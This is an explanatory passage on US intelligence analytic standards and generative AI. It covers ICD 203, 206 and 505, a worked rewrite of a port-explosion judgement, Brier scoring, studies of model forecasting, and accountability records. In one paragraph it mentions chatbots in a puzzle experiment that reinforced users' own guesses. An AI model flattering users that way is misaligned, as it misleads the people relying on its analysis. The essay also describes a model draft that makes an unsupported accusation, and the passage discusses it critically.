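A second directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires analysts to add a note wherever a judgement depends on a source. The note must give the source's originator, title and date, and an identifier that lets a reader find it. It should cite the most original source, so an analyst who reports the figure of 12 deaths should cite the ministry's statement rather than a reprint. A short description covers matters such as the source's access and possible bias, and can include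 the letter grade for reliability. ODNI also encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which of them agree or conflict.

### Whether the rules cover AI

Neither directive mentions AI. The amendments to ICD 203 since 2015 cover annual training and the official who handles complaints about biased analysis. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gave the 2015 versions of both. The official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, carried a notice that the agencies' policies were under review.

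In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US intelligence analyst, proposed adding a paragraph on generative AI to ICD 203. It would require analysts who use such tools to rely on their own judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon notes that the existing duty to describe "methodologies" could already cover stating what an AI tool did. But analysts may not know that AI sorted the data they searched.

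ODNI has put its rules on AI in separate documents. According to Federal News Network, a standard signed in December 2024 covers how to cite open sources, including the output of generative AI. ICD 505, ODNI's January 2025 directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject its output. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. Most of ICD 505 doesn't apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, but a finished report that draws on such a tool must still meet ICD 203.

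ICD 505 may change soon, because its rules on risk are based on a 2024 presidential memorandum that President Trump replaced in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum a burden on AI adoption. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies must now update their AI policies and review them every year. ICD 203 and ICD 206 aren't based on the 2024 memorandum.

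### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the system writes: "With high confidence, careless welding probably caused the explosion, which killed 12 people." An analyst could replace it with this:

> The explosion almost certainly killed 19 people (about 97%). The hospital registry (Thursday noon) and the fire-service log (pages 4–6) each list 19 deaths, and separate teams compiled them. The ministry gives 12, which may cover only bodies found at the scene. Welding likely ignited the stored chemicals (about 60%). I have low confidence in this because I rely on one mention of welding in the log and a video from an account with no track record. I assume the video shows the start of the fire. Another kind of accident is unlikely (about 30%), and sabotage is very unlikely (about 10%). Burn marks showing where the fire began could change these figures. A language model searched the 400 documents and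 wrote a first draft, and I read every passage cited here. (J. Moreno, Thursday, 18:00)

The 97% comes from the odds of 35 to 1 worked out earlier, and it assumes that 12 is the only alternative to 19. The analyst estimated the other three figures, which add up to 100%.

| Change | What it adds |
|---|---|
| **The toll becomes 19, and the text explains the 12** | The reader learns that the sources disagree and which number has better support. |
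| **"Probably" becomes "likely (about 60%)"** | Someone can score the judgement later. |
| **Confidence has its own sentence and a reason** | The reader knows that the 60% could easily change. |
| **"Careless" disappears** | The text no longer accuses a worker of something that no document reports. |
| **The sources have names, dates and descriptions** | The reader can open them and judge whether they are independent. |
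| **The text states an assumption** | If the video turns out to show a later fire, the reader knows which judgement to doubt. |
| **The alternatives have probabilities** | The reader can plan for the 40% chance that welding wasn't the cause. |
| **The text says what would change the figures** | Investigators know what to look for. |
| **The analyst signs and describes the model's part** | The reader knows whom to ask and what a person has checked. |

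McMahon gives a similar example of a loaded word. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, an AI tool should report those facts before it suggests that he was trying to avoid being followed.

A judgement can meet all these requirements and still be wrong. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that formal standards can turn into a performance with little connection to the agencies' actual work. Comparing the stated probabilities with what happened can show whether the analysis is any good.

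### Scoring the probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures how close a set of forecasts came to the outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
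|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.09 |

The average is 0.17. Someone who always said 0.5 would score 0.25, so these forecasts were better than that.

The score rewards honesty. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

which is lowest when f equals p. A forecaster who correctly believes that something is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 90% to sound decisive raises it to 0.25, the same as saying 50%.

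Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In the example, someone who said 0.5 every time would be perfectly calibrated, because two of the four events happened, but wouldn't help anyone tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. If we group forecasts that gave the same probability, the score splits into three parts:

$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k - \bar o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

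Group k has n_k forecasts of f_k, and a share ō_k of those events happened. The share for all events is ō. The first part is the calibration error, and the second measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. The third depends only on the events. For the four forecasts, this gives 0.045 − 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.17.

Four forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. Even with 100 separate forecasts of 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually see between 61 and 79 come true.

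Scoring also needs a known outcome. "The port will reopen by 1 June" can be scored on 1 June, and a judgement about the cause can be scored if an inquiry later establishes it. "The safety inspections were inadequate" may never be scorable, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what counts as adequate. The analyst could instead forecast that the inquiry will find a breach of a particular rule by December. That forecast can be scored, but the score shows how well the analyst predicted the inquiry's finding, not whether the inspections were adequate.

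### How well models estimate probabilities

Models can easily produce probabilities, but there is limited evidence on how good these are in an unfolding crisis. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied models' answers about the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They chose 11 moments in the first days and gave the models only the news public at each one. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many parties. At first the models tended to expect rapid containment, but later they moved towards expecting a longer conflict.

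The study has 42 questions with checkable answers, but they all concern one conflict, so a single wrong assumption could make many answers wrong. Li and colleagues also warn that some events that had not happened could still happen, so they don't treat the questions as a forecasting benchmark. Setting a deadline for each question would make it easier to score.

They cite ForecastBench, a 2024 test in which models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters, though those models are now old. They also cite a 2025 study which found that models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new evidence arrived. The strongest models in the experiment by Shao and colleagues did much better, but only with numbers given in the prompt.

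None of this justifies copying a model's "70%" into a report. An analyst can score the system's probabilities for past accidents against what investigators found. Each kind of question needs a separate score, because a good record on reopening dates wouldn't show that the system can judge whether an accident was sabotage.

### How a model can shape the question

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at NIU, argued in June 2026 that models affect analysts before they reach a judgement that can be scored. Earlier technology mostly supplied more data or processed it faster, and people still did the reasoning. Generative AI suggests hypotheses and builds explanations, so it influences how analysts frame a problem and which answers they consider. A colleague does this too, but a model can do it at every stage and for many analysts at once.

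She expects several harms. Analysts may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, or accept it without checking when short of time. Models may push them towards the most common interpretation. Junior analysts may learn less if they consult a model instead of working through a problem with a mentor.

In the port case, the analyst might first ask for possible causes and get welding, an electrical fault and sabotage. If the chemicals had heated up by themselves, the analyst could check every citation and still never consider the right answer.

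Pfaff reports no experiment that measures this effect in analysts. She relies largely on a theory that thinking is spread across people and their tools. The puzzle experiment by Batista and Griffiths gives related evidence, but its chatbots reinforced users' own guesses, while Pfaff is more concerned with ideas that come from the model. She also claims that AI can't think, and points out that models produce text saying they can't generate new knowledge. Such text is poor evidence, because training shapes how a model describes itself. Her main argument doesn't need that claim, since even a printed checklist can limit what people consider.

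| Her recommendation | In the port case | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate AI's contributions from human ones, and describe the prompts** | Record that the model suggested the three causes. | An analyst may adopt a model's idea and write every word about it personally. |
| **Protect dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis** | Ask a colleague to argue for a fourth cause. | The colleague may think of the same three after seeing the model's list. |
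| **Use several models together with human judgement** | Ask another company's model for causes. | Models can share errors, as their ratings of news outlets showed. |
| **Train analysts in the limits of AI** | Show them convincing summaries that proved false. | Training doesn't give them time to check. |
| **Audit the use of AI and review mistakes** | After the inquiry, find out where a wrong cause first appeared. | Reviewers can do this only if someone kept the logs. |

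An analyst can deal with the first two difficulties by writing down possible causes before using the model and asking the colleague to do the same. They can then see what the model added and whether it left anything out.

### The case for delegating more

Human analysts also make mistakes and copy one another's assumptions. Intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2002 without using language models. A fair test therefore compares the reports analysts write with a model to those they write without one. A model that makes more errors than an analyst could still improve the final report if it leaves the analyst more time for checking.

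Suppose an analyst working alone gets 10% of claims wrong and has no time to check them. A model's draft gets 15% wrong, but the analyst then has time to catch a share c of the errors. The final error rate is

$$0.15\,(1-c)$$

which is below 10% if the analyst catches more than a third of them. If checking a claim reveals an error 60% of the time when there is one, the analyst has to check about 56% of the claims, chosen at random. An analyst who checks only a quarter ends up with an error rate of almost 13%, which is worse than working alone. The calculation also leaves out Pfaff's main concern, because checking the claims in a draft doesn't reveal a cause that the draft never mentioned.

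The time saved may not go into checking. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* points out that an analyst may get a result in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment or for someone to validate the sources. If managers ask for more reports because drafting is faster, each may get less checking than before.

A trial could show which effect is larger, but McMahon cites none on intelligence analysts. In the 2022 and 2023 studies he cites of other knowledge workers, some people did better with AI, while others did worse because they used it for tasks it handled badly or let it replace their own judgement. The models have changed since then, but people can still rely on them too much.

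A useful trial would randomly assign analysts to work with or without a model on files from resolved accidents, with the same deadline for everyone. Researchers could then compare Brier scores, unsupported claims and missed explanations. They should include some files on which the model is wrong, to test whether analysts notice its errors.

### Who answers for the judgement

ICD 505 makes the agencies' staff responsible for analysis they derive from AI, so the analyst who signs the port report is responsible for the choice of sources. The signature means little if the analyst can't explain the judgement. A manager who allows 20 minutes to check a report with 300 claims shares responsibility for what the analyst misses.

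A later reader also needs a record of how the analyst reached the judgement. For the port report, it should contain:

- the first question, and the causes the analyst listed before using the model;
- the model's name and version, the prompts and the full output, because the same model may answer differently next time or may no longer be available;
- copies of the documents, including the registry as it stood that day;
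- which passages a person read, and who read them;
- each change to a probability, with the reason.

ICD 206 already requires agencies to keep a record of sources that can change or disappear, such as the transcript of a chat session. The usual minimum is one year. An inquiry into a port explosion could take longer, so the analyst should keep the record at least until the inquiry ends.

A correction also needs to identify the faulty claim and the evidence against it. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether an agency has fixed an error or removed an unwelcome conclusion. In 2026 the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports, saying that it was removing bias, and published three of them in redacted form. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, one former reviewer of the president's daily intelligence briefing examined those three and argued that the agency hadn't justified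 its decision.

Suppose the inquiry finds that the port video shows a second fire an hour after the explosion. Anyone with the record can see that the 60% probability given to welding depended on the video and that the death toll didn't. The analyst can then re-estimate the probability without the video and publish the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change.
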